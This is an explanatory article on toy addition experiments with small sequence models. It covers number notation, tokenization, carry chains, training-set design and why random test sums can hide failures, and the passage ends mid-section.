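# Toy addition experiments: what small synthetic tasks show about sequence models, and what they do not

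## Addition as a test task for sequence models

Toy addition experiments train small neural networks to add whole numbers. The network reads a sum as a string of characters, such as 478+356=, and writes the answer as another string, one digit at a time. Researchers choose addition because they know the right answer to every sum, a method that always works, and which sums are hard and why. When a network makes a mistake, they can identify the column and often the reason. Addition is a toy task, meaning an artificial task whose rules, data and answers the researcher fully controls. Researchers hope that a task small enough to understand completely will teach them something about large language models, which no one yet fully understands.

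### From one string to another

The general name for turning one string of symbols into another is sequence-to-sequence learning. Neubig (2017), in *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models*, applies the term to any model that maps one sequence to another, and points out that on this definition every computer program is one. Translation is the standard example. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, trained one network to read an English sentence and pack it into a list of numbers of fixed length, and a second network to write the French sentence from that list. Call the list v and the French words y₁, y₂ and so on. The second network gives the whole translation a probability that is a product, with one factor per word:

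p(y₁, …, y_T | v) = p(y₁ | v) × p(y₂ | v, y₁) × … × p(y_T | v, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Each factor depends on the words before it. A model that generates text one piece at a time, with each piece depending on the earlier ones, is called autoregressive. Today's large language models generally work this way.

Sequence models process text in pieces called tokens. In toy addition, a token is usually one digit. Large models often use tokens of up to three digits. According to *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), the open models Llama 3 and OLMo 2 have tokens such as "147", while Gemma 2 uses a separate token for each digit. Some older systems split numbers irregularly. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) give an example in which 132 is split into "1" and "32", but 232 into "23" and "2".

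An autoregressive model predicts each digit from the digits it has already written, so an early mistake can cause later ones. If the right answer is 834 and the model writes 7 first, it must then choose a second digit to follow the 7. With teacher forcing, the researcher replaces the 7 with the correct 8 before the model predicts the next digit. Models are normally trained this way. They are sometimes scored this way too, which tends to overstate how well they add on their own, because an early mistake cannot affect later digits.

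Two training runs with the same code and data can produce different networks. Each run starts from random weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and takes its examples in random order, both determined by a number called the random seed. Sutskever and colleagues found that five networks differing only in starting weights and data order translated better as a group than a single one did. But this variation is a nuisance in experiments, because a result from one run may be due to the seed.

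Most networks in this field are now transformers, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token position and updates all the lists at each layer. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions, so the position where an answer digit must appear can use the digits it depends on. A feed-forward network then processes the result at each position separately, using the same weights. Attention alone does not account for token order, so the designer also has to supply information about position. How the designer does this matters a lot in arithmetic, where a 4 can mean four or four hundred. Attention might collect the two digits of a column and the feed-forward network might add them, but researchers have to check whether trained networks divide the work this way.

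### One sum, column by column

For a model with one token per digit, the question in 478 + 356 = 834 is eight tokens long: 4, 7, 8, +, 3, 5, 6, =. The answer adds three more, and usually a token that marks the end. Nothing in the input shows that the 8 and the 6 are in the same column, or even that 6 is one more than 5. Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) pointed out in *Learning to Execute* that consistently replacing every character with a different one would leave the task exactly as hard for their network.

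To add 478 + 356 by hand, we work from right to left. In the units column, 8 + 6 = 14, so we write 4 and carry 1. In the tens column, 7 + 5 plus the carry is 13, so we write 3 and carry 1. In the hundreds column, 4 + 3 plus the carry is 8. The model writes the answer from left to right, so its first token is the 8. To choose 8 over 7, it needs the carry from the tens column before it has written any digits.

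Each column follows the same rule. It takes two digits, a and b, and a carry c that is 0 or 1. With s = a + b + c, the answer digit is the last digit of s, and the column carries 1 to the next if s is 10 or more. The 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases cover everything there is to learn about single columns. The difficulty is in connecting the columns, and it depends on the digit sum a + b, before any carry is added.

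| Digit sum of the column | What happens to carries | Share of random digit pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | makes a carry, whatever comes in | 45% |
| exactly 9 | passes on a carry if one comes in | 10% |
| 8 or less | stops any carry | 45% |

In 478 + 356, the units and tens columns each produce a carry, and the hundreds column does not. No column's digits add up to 9, so each carry depends only on the two digits in the column that produces it. In 478 + 326, the tens digits add up to 9, so the tens column produces a carry only if it receives one from the units. It does receive one, and the answer is 804. If the 8 in 478 is changed to a 1, the units no longer produce a carry and the answer is 797, so changing one digit of the question changes all three digits of the answer. A carry that passes through one or more columns whose digits add up to 9 is called a carry chain, and a long chain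 makes the first digit of an answer depend on digits at the far end of the numbers being added.

### Why researchers chose addition

Most language tasks have no single right answer. Sutskever and colleagues had to mark translations with BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation, which penalises a good translation that uses different words. A sum has one answer, so a short program can write and mark millions of them. There are about 10¹⁸ ordered pairs of numbers with up to nine digits, so there is no shortage of new test sums. Numbers below 100 form only 10,000 ordered pairs, few enough to train a network on all of them, as Shintani (2026) did in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*. Those pairs contain all 200 column cases, so if the network later fails on longer numbers, the cause cannot be a column case missing from its training.

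*Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2019) gives similar reasons for generating mathematics questions by program instead of collecting them from people: more examples, better guarantees that the answers are correct, and precise control over difficulty. In addition problems, researchers can control every column, and they need to, because random sums hardly test carry chains. A carry runs into a column whose digits sum to 9 one time in ten, and into three such columns in a row one time in a thousand. A network could therefore handle long chains badly and still do very well on random sums, so researchers have to construct sums with long chains to test this ability.

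Researchers can also compare the network's internal computations with the steps of the school method of addition. For translating a sentence, nobody has a comparable step-by-step account to use.

### A short history, from 1985 to GPT-3

Neural networks had trouble with addition as early as 1985. That year, Rumelhart and colleagues wrote a paper on backpropagation, which is still the standard way of training networks. According to Nogueira and colleagues, the paper identified addition as the only problem that reliably left the network stuck in a poor solution.

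In 2014, Zaremba and Sutskever set the pattern for later work. They used an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a string one character at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. The network had two layers and about 2.5 million parameters, and they used it mainly to predict the output of short Python programs. Because it was hard to judge whether 50% accuracy on such programs was impressive, they also tested it on a more familiar task, addition, with inputs such as print(398345+425098). Both numbers always had the same length, so the network did not have to line up the columns.

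The curriculum, meaning the schedule of easy and hard examples, made 9-digit sums learnable. The obvious schedule starts with one-digit numbers and adds a digit whenever progress stalls. On the program task, this sometimes did worse than no curriculum. The best addition result came from combining two kinds of examples. Some followed the rising schedule, and others had a length drawn at random from the whole range, so the network always trained on some hard sums. This combination reached 99% accuracy on 9-digit numbers, far above the obvious schedule. Zaremba and Sutskever guessed that a network trained only on short numbers spreads them over its whole memory, and then has to reorganise that memory each time the numbers get longer.

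Zaremba and Sutskever measured the 99% accuracy with teacher forcing, and warned that the network would almost surely score lower if it had to generate the whole output on its own. They put chance level on the program task at 8.3%, or one in twelve possible characters, which implies that they scored each character separately. If the same holds for the sums and errors fell independently, the network would have got about nine in ten whole answers right.

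Zaremba and Sutskever also acknowledged that they did not know how heavily their network relied on memorised sums, because its training and test sums came from the same distribution. A network could memorise every sum of two-digit numbers and then add longer numbers in blocks of two digits, dropping the carries between blocks. On random 9-digit numbers, this method would get about three-quarters of the digits right, but only about one whole answer in fifteen.

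Others soon took up the task. Kalchbrenner, Danihelka and Graves, in *Grid Long Short-Term Memory* (2015), fixed the numbers at 15 digits, dropped the curriculum and stopped feeding the network the digits already written. Kaiser and Sutskever's Neural GPU, from the same year, seemed, on ordinary test sums, to have learned a general rule. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) called addition a well-known task that LSTMs need a curriculum to learn in reasonable time.

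Saxton and colleagues extended the tests to school mathematics, with two million training questions for each type of problem. They scored answers by exact match, which requires every character to be correct. A transformer with 30 million parameters averaged 76% on new questions similar to those in training and 50% on questions beyond the training range, such as those with larger numbers or more terms. It scored 90% or more on adding and subtracting several numbers, but only around 50% when a question mixed all four operations with brackets. Saxton and colleagues took this gap as evidence that the network had learned shallow tricks and could not work through intermediate results.

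Saxton and colleagues' oddest finding concerns sums of the form 1 + 1 + … + 1. Their networks were correct for up to six ones but answered 6 for seven ones. Yet the networks had trained on sums of up to ten random numbers, and could correctly add seven numbers that included −936 and −297. The researchers said they had no good explanation.

All these networks were trained only on exercises that researchers created. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on general text, and Brown and colleagues tested its arithmetic in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) without training it for arithmetic. They put solved examples in the prompt and asked questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?" Each test had 2,000 random questions, and only exact answers counted as correct. The full model, with 175 billion parameters, scored 100% on two-digit addition, 80.2% on three-digit addition, 25.5%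 on four-digit addition, and 9 to 10% on five-digit addition and subtraction. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit sums in their test and found only 17, far too few for memorization to explain the score. The wrong answers often left out a carried 1, which suggests that the model was attempting the calculation.

Accuracy on two-digit addition rose sharply with model size. The version with 6.7 billion parameters scored 11.9%, the one with 13 billion scored 55.5%, and the full model made no mistakes. Researchers later disputed whether jumps like this reflect the models or the all-or-nothing scoring.

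### From small networks to large ones

Models pretrained on general text now solve short sums reliably. *Modular Arithmetic* reports scores of 98.5% to 100% on simple addition for four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Researchers still use longer sums as a test. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 propagate carries when adding two numbers of equal length.

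Addition allows a clean experiment on a small network. Shintani trained a tiny transformer on all the two-digit sums, and it got 92% of them exactly right. When Shintani wrote the same sums with an extra zero in front of each number, 049+007 instead of 49+07, the score fell to 0.08%. The quantities and carries were unchanged, so the layout must have caused the drop. Nobody can run such a clean test on a model trained on a large part of the internet, because nobody can list every sum in its training data and every way each sum was written.

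Layout may matter less to a large model, which has seen numbers in countless formats and may have learned several ways of adding them. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) expected a model good at arithmetic to have learned general rules, but found that Gemma-2-2b, a small pretrained model from Google, had not. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers a formula for how accuracy changes with the length of the numbers. The formula fitted Gemini Flash and DeepSeek but failed completely for Gemini Pro, whose errors followed an erratic pattern. The paper suggests that Pro may switch methods from one length to another. When the prompt prescribed a method, split each number into a list of digits and never used the word "addition", Pro's accuracy fitted the formula too. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because the new prompt also made the model write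 out every intermediate step.

A controlled experiment can isolate a cause, but that cause may not act the same way in a model trained on broad data. This matters most when studying whether improvement is gradual or sudden. On toy sums, the share of correct digits often rises gradually, while the share of fully correct answers stays near zero and then jumps. Researchers disagree about whether the gradual curve can help predict when a larger model will master a real task.

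## How the numbers are written and the training sums chosen

The notation used for a sum can make it easy or hard for a network to learn. An autoregressive model writes its output one token at a time, so the notation determines how much of the calculation it must finish before writing the first token. The table shows 478 + 56 = 534 in four forms, with one token per digit. In the last row, A marks an answer digit and C the carry into the next column.

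| Form | How the sum is written | What the model needs before its first digit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 478+56=534 | whether a carry reaches the hundreds column, and how long the answer is |
| Zero-padded | 478+056=0534 | whether a carry leaves the hundreds column |
| Reversed | 478+56=435 | the units digits, 8 and 6 |
| Scratchpad | 478+56= A→4, C→1; A→3, C→1; A→5, C→0; 534 | the units digits, 8 and 6 |

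Lee, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, prove that any method that writes the highest digit first needs every digit of the question from the start. Their proof uses numbers made of nines. The answer to 999 + 0 begins with 9, but the answers to 999 + 1, 999 + 10 and 999 + 100 all begin with 1, so changing any digit of the second number can change the first digit of the answer. But this is a worst case. On random three-digit sums, a model could choose the hundreds digit without looking at the units by assuming that tens digits adding up to 9 never produce a carry. It would get the hundreds digit wrong only when the tens digits add up to 9 and the units carry, which happens in 4.5% of sums.

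With reversed output, each digit depends on two digits of the question and one carry. The model never writes the carry down, but it can be recovered from the previous column. The two question digits in that column determine the carry unless they add up to 9. In that case, the model has written 0 if there is a carry and 9 if there is none. The model therefore never needs to look back more than one column, even in a long carry chain.

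A scratchpad is a space where the model writes intermediate steps before its answer. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *Show Your Work*, and argued that a transformer with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of computation before each token, however hard the problem is. Each extra token gives the model another pass through the layers, and it can read the carries from the scratchpad. To write the final answer, it then only has to copy digits in the right order.

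This changes if a token can hold several digits. A model with three-digit tokens writes 534 in a single step, so it has to solve the whole sum at once, as *Modular Arithmetic* points out.

### Position tokens and scratchpads in 2021

Nogueira and colleagues tested seven ways of writing numbers. They trained T5, a pretrained language model with 220 million parameters, on only 1,000 sums at a time and required exact answers.

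| How 832 is written | Accuracy after training on 1,000 sums |
|---|---|
| 832, split into irregular subword tokens | poor at two digits, zero from five digits |
| 8 3 2 | falls to zero at 15 digits |
| 8_3_2 | falls to zero at 15 digits |
| 0 8 3 2 | about 20% at 15 digits |
| eight hundred thirty-two | 40–60% from 5 to 15 digits, fails at 20 |
| 8 100 3 10 2 | close to 100% up to 15 digits |
| 8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0 | close to 100% up to 15 digits |

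The last two forms put a position token after a digit to give its place value, so the model does not have to count digits to match them up. With these tokens, T5 models learned to add numbers of up to 60 digits. But Nogueira and colleagues trained those models for 100,000 steps of 128 sums each, which is about 128 times as many examples as in the runs in the table. The difference between five digits and 60 therefore partly reflects the extra training.

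More training data nearly closed the gap between notations. On sums of up to 30 digits, almost every notation passed 99.9% accuracy once the training set reached ten million examples. Even the irregular subword tokens, which had failed at five digits, reached 97.9%. Digit order also hardly mattered after long training with position tokens. All four model sizes scored at least 99.8% on sums of up to 60 digits, whether the digits were in the usual or reversed order.

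Pretraining also made a large difference. With 1,000 examples of 15-digit addition, the pretrained model scored 99.3% and the same design trained from scratch scored zero. The pretrained model also scored 97.6% in base 19, which it is very unlikely to have seen before, so its accuracy did not come only from sums memorized in pretraining.

In the same year, Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters on sums of one to eight digits. Models above a certain size learned the task with a scratchpad, but no model learned it without one. A T5 model with only 60 million parameters added numbers of up to 60 digits without a scratchpad, using position tokens and 80 times as many training examples as Nye and colleagues used. Their models' failures therefore don't show that a billion-parameter transformer cannot learn to add eight-digit numbers directly.

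### Lee and colleagues' four formats

To separate such influences, Lee and colleagues compared plain sums, reversed sums and two kinds of scratchpad. The simplified scratchpad resembles the last row of the first table. The detailed one also repeats the remaining digits at each step and writes out each small addition, such as 8+7+0=15. *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (2022) had already used scratchpads at two levels of detail in prompts. Lee and colleagues mainly used NanoGPT, a small transformer with 10.6 million parameters, and repeated some experiments on GPT-2 models with up to 124 million. Most models started from random weights.

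| Format | Training sums needed for 100% on three-digit addition | Tokens per sum |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | never reached | 13 |
| Reversed | more than 4,000 | 15 |
| Simplified scratchpad | 2,000 | 64 |
| Detailed scratchpad | 1,000 | 281 |

More detailed formats needed fewer sums, but each sum was longer. Multiplying the columns gives a little over 60,000 tokens for the reversed format, 128,000 for the simplified scratchpad and 281,000 for the detailed one. The detailed scratchpad is best if examples are scarce, but reversed sums make the smallest training file.

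When Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with "#" or random characters, most of the benefit disappeared, so the extra length alone explained little of it. The choice of steps mattered too. In subtraction, a scratchpad that went straight to the columns reached 100% accuracy, while one that began by comparing the two numbers reached only 89.9% because the model often misjudged which was larger.

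The advantage of reversed sums over plain ones is harder to interpret because Lee and colleagues also put a dollar sign before and after each reversed sum, but not around the plain ones. Adding the dollar signs to plain sums raised accuracy from 88.17% to 97.76%, and zero-padding had almost the same effect. Most of the accuracy gap between bare plain sums and near-perfect reversed ones therefore doesn't come from digit order. Reversed sums still did better when both formats had the dollar signs, especially with little training data.

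The errors in the plain format support this reading. The model scored 97.0% on sums of two three-digit numbers, 61.2% on a three-digit number plus a two-digit number, and 27.8% on a two-digit number plus a one-digit number. If we weight these scores by how often each combination comes up in random sums, about two-thirds of the errors involve a number with fewer than three digits, though such sums make up only 19% of the total. Long carry chains cannot be the reason, since shorter numbers leave less room for them. Lee and colleagues suspected that some combinations were too rare in training. Trouble lining up the columns could also explain the errors, since padding helped so much.

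The scratchpad models trained on more tokens than the plain and reversed models, about 820 million compared with about 330 million, but on fewer sums. A detailed scratchpad is so long that its model trained on only about 3 million sums, counting repeats, compared with 22 million for the reversed model.

For numbers of up to ten digits, the reversed and scratchpad formats needed roughly the same amount of data at every length, while the plain format needed more as the numbers got longer. The pattern appeared again when Lee and colleagues taught a trained model to handle one more digit: the reversed and scratchpad formats needed between 1,000 and 5,000 examples of the new length, and the plain format needed far more.

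Later work confirms that digit order matters, though reversed order is not always best. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLMs Beyond Next Token Prediction*, tried all 24 possible orders for the four answer digits of three-digit addition. Reversed order came first with 99.99% accuracy, and the usual order came 18th with 85.09%. They stopped every run soon after the best order had levelled off, so the usual order might have scored higher with more training. For two-digit multiplication, reversed order came fourth. An automatic search for easily learned orders, in *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation* (2025), rediscovered reversed order for multiplication when the answer had 10 or 20 digits, but failed on longer answers.

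### Choosing the training sums

Random sampling gives a network very few small numbers. If both numbers are drawn evenly from 0 to 999, only one sum in 10,000 has two one-digit numbers. Lee and colleagues therefore built a balanced set of 10,000 sums. It contained all 100 sums of two one-digit numbers, 900 two-digit sums and 9,000 three-digit sums, with equal numbers of sums with zero, one, two and three carries.

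With zero-padded numbers, random sampling gave 97.74% accuracy overall, and balancing the carries raised this only to 98.29%. The gains were larger for rare cases. Accuracy on two-digit sums rose from 96.20% to 99.70%, and on sums with three carries from 94.98% to 98.22%. Accuracy on sums with one carry fell by about a point, probably because the balanced set contained fewer of them.

A training set balanced by number of carries can still contain few long carry chains. In 555 + 666, for example, all three columns carry, but each would do so without a carry from the column to its right, so there is no chain.

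In *MicroAdder*, Zarechnev (2026) deliberately added such chains to the training sums for networks of about 75 parameters that had to add ten-digit numbers. When 30% of the training mix focused on carries, only about one random seed in ten succeeded. When the share was 80% and a fixed schedule phased these sums out, all three seeds succeeded. Three successes out of three would be very unlikely at the earlier rate, so the improvement is probably real. But Zarechnev changed the share and the schedule together, so either could be responsible.

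Lee and colleagues also tested training sets with gaps. When they removed 500 of the 1,000 possible numbers, the reversed model still scored 100% on sums containing them. It scored lower when a digit never appeared in one column during training. Trained without any 5s in the units column, it scored 90.3% on sums with a 5 there. The model had evidently not memorised whole numbers, but what it learned about a digit in one column did not fully carry over to the others.

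### Mixing sums with text, and larger models

Large language models are trained on ordinary text with arithmetic scattered through it. Lee and colleagues imitated this by inserting sums between passages of Shakespeare, about 1.1 million characters in all. Their small model learned both the text and the addition, and it added better when the prompt began with a few solved sums. With such a prompt and 40,000 plain sums in training, its addition was almost perfect.

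In a separate model trained only on sums, wrong examples in the prompt helped about as much as correct ones. The examples apparently showed the model what kind of text to write without teaching it anything about addition. Putting ordinary text before a question hurt the performance of this model, whose training data contained no ordinary text.

The researchers then fine-tuned three pretrained versions of GPT-3 by training each one further on 1,000 examples in one format. Davinci was the largest of the three and Ada the smallest.

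| Task and model | Plain | Reversed | Simplified scratchpad | Detailed scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, Davinci | 34% | 80.9% | 88.7% | 99.5% |
| Addition, Curie | 1.4% | 12.3% | 10.7% | 99.7% |
| Addition, Ada | 0.3% | 6.3% | 0.6% | 99.8% |
| Subtraction, Davinci | 84.8% | 66.0% | 15.4% | 99.5% |

With the detailed scratchpad, the smallest model added as well as the largest. The ranking of the other formats depended on the task. Reversing the answer helped Davinci add but made it worse at subtraction. Lee and colleagues suggested that a pretrained model has to unlearn the usual notation, which may be true but does not explain why reversing helped with addition.

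The effect is much smaller in a newer model than in these older GPT-3 models. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-Math, a pretrained model specialised in mathematics, which then scored 99.3% on plain three-digit sums and 99.8% on reversed ones. For short sums, a notation that makes a large difference to a small network may hardly matter to a model that can already add.

### One, two or three digits per token

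Grouping digits makes numbers shorter but gives the network more to learn. Three-digit tokens amount to writing numbers in base 1,000, with a separate symbol for each value from 0 to 999. Each column of a sum combines two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are 200 possible cases in base 10, 20,000 in base 100, and two million in base 1,000.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems*, compared the three bases on five open models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The training sets had 8,192 to 524,288 sums, with numbers of up to ten digits. When they trained the models from scratch, base 10 needed less data than the other two bases at every model size. They attributed this to how often the model sees each token. Each token appears at least ten times as often in base 10 as in the other bases.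 In base 1,000, even the largest training set held at most about 2.1 million columns, or roughly one for each possible case.

Base 10's advantage almost vanished when the researchers fine-tuned pretrained models. Pythia's pretraining had used tokens of several digits, which should have favoured the larger bases, but base 10 did about as well. Part of its advantage in models trained from scratch may come from extra training, because the same sum takes up more tokens in base 10. The researchers did not search thoroughly for the best training settings, and some of their runs were unstable.

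The base also changes what counts as a long number. A fine-tuned base-1,000 model got 90% of sums right when one number had 11 digits and the other had up to eight, though it had trained only on numbers of up to ten digits. Ten-digit and 11-digit numbers both fit into four tokens. Accuracy fell to zero once a number needed a fifth token.

*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) repeated the comparison of one-digit and three-digit tokens on small models trained from scratch, and one-digit tokens again did better. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) examined how networks trained on six-digit addition represent numbers internally. The representations encoded a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 and 10 when the networks used three-digit tokens, but not when most numbers were single tokens.

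Developers split numbers into tokens in different ways. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models use one token per digit, while OpenAI's open models use tokens of up to three digits. Researchers' choices vary too. For example, *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) writes its numbers in base 100. These differences make scores hard to compare.

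### Claims that a network cannot add

In 2026 Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of Lee's co-authors, set a public challenge called AdderBoard to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Entrants may reverse the digits and add separators. The leaderboard lists a trained network with 62 parameters and one with 10 whose weights its designer set directly. Zarechnev trained a network with 57 parameters, using zero-padded numbers written units first in both question and answer. An AI agent described in *Infinity Machine* (2026) designed a network with five parameters that got all 10,010 test sums right. These counts leave out fixed position encodings.

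Lee's plain-format model never mastered three-digit sums, although its 10.6 million parameters were clearly enough for the task. A network with hand-set weights shows that the architecture can represent addition, and a successful training run shows that training can find a solution. A failed run shows only that training did not find one with that notation and those training sums in the time allowed.

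The way training examples are loaded can make a network fail at addition. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), small networks scored 84% on addition when training examples followed one another in a continuous stream. They scored 4% when each 256-token block held one problem and the rest of the block was empty. Both runs had 5,000 steps, but the first contained 5.12 million useful tokens and the second about 900,000.

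A fair comparison of architectures uses the same notation, the same sums and the same amount of training. When the notation itself is being compared, researchers have to say whether equal training means equal sums, tokens or steps, because a scratchpad makes it impossible to match all three at once. When training stops can also change the conclusion. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), a network needed about 60,000 steps to learn addition without a scratchpad, 10,000 with a short one and 1,000 with a fuller one. If the researchers had stopped at 10,000 steps, they could have concluded that the network needs a scratchpad to add.

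## Test sums that separate a general rule from a shortcut

A network that gets 99.9% of random sums right may have learned a rule that works for every sum, or a shortcut that works for most sums and fails on the rest. Testing on random sums often won't show which it learned, because the sums on which a good shortcut fails rarely come up.

### How rare long carry chains are

A model can score about 99.97% on sums of two ten-digit numbers with random digits even if it gets every sum wrong in which a carry passes through at least four columns, provided it gets the others right. Each column makes a carry with probability 0.45 and passes one on with probability 0.10. One column must make the carry and the next four must pass it on, which happens at any given place with probability 0.45 × 0.1⁴ = 0.000045. The carry needs four columns to its left, so it can start in any of the six lowest columns,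 and such chains start about 6 × 0.000045 = 0.00027 times per sum.

| A carry passes through at least | Share of random ten-digit sums | Expected number in a test of 10,000 | Score of a model that fails on all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| one column | 35% | 3,500 | 65% |
| two columns | 3.6% | 360 | 96.4% |
| three columns | 0.3% | 31 | 99.7% |
| four columns | 0.03% | 3 | 99.97% |
| five columns | 0.002% | 0.2 | 99.998% |

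About three in four tests of 1,000 random sums would contain no carry chain through four or more columns. Adding a few hard sums by hand does not help if the score averages them with many random ones. Papailiopoulos's AdderBoard test has ten edge cases and 10,000 random sums, with a pass mark of 99%, so a network could fail all ten edge cases and every sum with a carry chain through three or more columns and still pass.

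Longer numbers only slightly increase the length of the longest carry chain that a test is likely to contain. A number with ten times as many digits has about ten times as many places for a chain to start, but each extra column makes a chain ten times rarer. Going from ten digits to 100 therefore adds only about one column.

### The Neural GPU

This matters for one of the best early results on addition. Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, introduced a network that stores the whole problem in a grid of numbers and repeatedly updates each cell from its neighbours, with more updates for longer inputs. They trained it on binary numbers of up to 20 bits and found no errors in addition or multiplication on numbers of up to 2,000 bits, even though they counted an answer as wrong if any bit was wrong. An LSTM trained on the same addition task fell to 73% accuracy at 25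 bits and to zero at 100.

Kaiser and Sutskever reported that each result came from a search over 729 training runs with different settings and random seeds, and that usually only a few of those runs produced a network that worked at 2,000 bits. The test sums are a larger problem, because the numbers were 100 times longer than the 20-bit training numbers but their carry chains were mostly short enough to fit in the training sums. In binary, a column makes a carry when both bits are 1, which happens a quarter of the time, and passes one on when exactly one bit is 1, which happens half the time. The longest chain in a typical random 2,000-bit sum therefore passes through only about nine columns, and about one such sum in 2,000 has a chain through 20 or more.

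Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, tested their networks on sums constructed to have long carries. The networks got more than 99% of much longer random sums right, again counting one wrong digit in a 100-digit answer as a failure. But the binary networks typically failed when a carry travelled more than about 20 places, and most of the decimal ones became unreliable beyond six. A decimal carry through seven or more places occurs in about one random 100-digit sum in 240,000, so a random test of any ordinary size would have missed the problem.

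Price and colleagues tried to fix this by adding long carries to the training data, using 20-digit numbers. The networks then usually handled carries of length 20 but not of length 30, so the extra examples only raised the limit.

Price and colleagues trained a decimal addition network with 1,121 different seeds and recorded the carry length at which each network began to get more than half of the sums wrong. This was between 7 and 9 digits for 94% of the networks and 33 or more for another 5.5%, with almost none in between. Random sums could hardly have revealed this difference, because both groups handle the short carry chains that random sums contain. Even the best network failed beyond 112 digits, and a rough extrapolation suggested that finding one that could carry through 1,000 digits would take 200 million runs.

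The Neural GPU also failed on problems that look easy. One network made errors on fewer than 1% of random 100-digit multiplications and answered 2 × 2 correctly. When each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it, a network answered with a long string of wrong digits. One network failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single-digit numbers padded this way. Which pairs failed depended on the random seed, so Price and colleagues concluded that averaging several networks would remove these errors. Averaging would not remove the errors on long carries, because the networks consistently shared those errors. A researcher with only one trained network could not have told whether an error was an accident of that run or a weakness shared by nearly all runs.

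### Why holding out random sums tests so little

A common way to test a network is to train it on a random 80% of the available sums and test it on the remaining 20%. Shintani, whose tiny transformer learned the sums of all pairs of numbers below 100, shows that this test reveals little. A lookup program can get every held-out sum right without calculating anything. It records the result for each combination of digits and carry that appears in a column of the training sums, then uses those records to answer new sums one column at a time.

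This is because each column case occurs in many sums. Each pair of units digits appears in 100 of the 10,000 sums, and each pair of tens digits appears with an incoming carry in 45 sums. Removing a random 20% of the sums practically never removes every example of a case.

A structured split instead holds out every sum of one kind. Shintani compared the lookup program with a second version that could also swap the two digits in a column, so it could use a recorded 3 + 8 to answer 8 + 3.

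| Sums held out for testing | Lookup program | Lookup program with swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Certain pairs of units digits | 0% | 85.0% |
| Certain combinations of tens digits and carry | 0% | 70.1% |
| Sums with sustained carries | 0% | 0% |
| Sums whose numbers appear in the other order in training | 9.1% | 100% |

A network that does well where both programs score zero must have learned something beyond looking up columns. Poor performance is harder to judge. If 7 and 8 never appear together in training, for example, the network has no direct evidence of their sum, so it may fail because of that gap as much as because it hasn't learned the rule.

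### The same sums in a different layout

To rule out missing information as the cause of failure, Shintani trained on all 10,000 sums and changed the test by putting an extra zero in front of each number. Exact match fell from 0.92 to 0.0008. Both scores are averages over five seeds, so one unlucky run cannot explain the fall.

This network may have failed partly because some answer digits fell at positions that the training sums had never used. The three-digit layout is three characters longer, and the network learned a separate set of weights for each position. But other ways of encoding position did not solve the problem. Two designs that build in place value or the symmetry of addition raised the share of correct characters under teacher forcing from 20% to 33% and 36%, while exact match stayed at zero.

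Only adding the three-digit versions to the training data made much difference. Exact match on them rose to 44%, while the score on the ordinary two-digit layout fell to 59%. The added data covered all 10,000 sums, including every sum in this test. The 44% therefore measures how well the network fitted its training data and gives little evidence about whether it could transfer a rule to a new layout.

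Exact match was still close to zero on genuine three-digit numbers. The training data were ambiguous for these sums. Two numbers below 100 add up to at most 198, so the hundreds digit of every training answer was 0 or 1 and always equalled the carry from the tens. A network could fit all 10,000 training sums by learning either that the hundreds digit is the carry or that it is the sum of the two numbers' hundreds digits plus the carry.

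Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, explain this kind of ambiguity with an argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit both ordinary addition and "quus", an operation that gives the usual sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. No finite list of past sums can show which operation the person was using. Barman and colleagues conclude that a high score on held-out sums, even unusually hard ones, does not establish that a model has learned the general rule.

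This is correct, but it applies to every finite test, including the tests of abstraction and recursion they propose as an improvement. A test can still rule out a particular rival rule if it includes sums for which the two rules give different answers. In three-digit sums, the rules give different hundreds digits. Shintani found that the network gave a much higher score to the digit that would signal a carry than to the true hundreds digit, which fits the rival rule.

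### Repairs with matched controls

Shintani next added training examples aimed at this error. Extra training can raise scores by itself, so a second network, the matched control, received the same amount of extra data in the form of duplicates of familiar sums. Only the targeted examples reversed the network's preference for the carry digit, so their content must have made the difference.

Yet exact match on three-digit sums rose only to between 2.5% and 4.5%, because the targeted examples had fixed the upper digits but not the lower ones. On sums with no carry into the hundreds, the share of answers with the top two digits right rose from almost zero to 69%, but only 5% of those answers also had both lower digits right. Shintani then added examples that targeted the remaining errors. The table gives exact match on the hardest group, sums that carry into the thousands.

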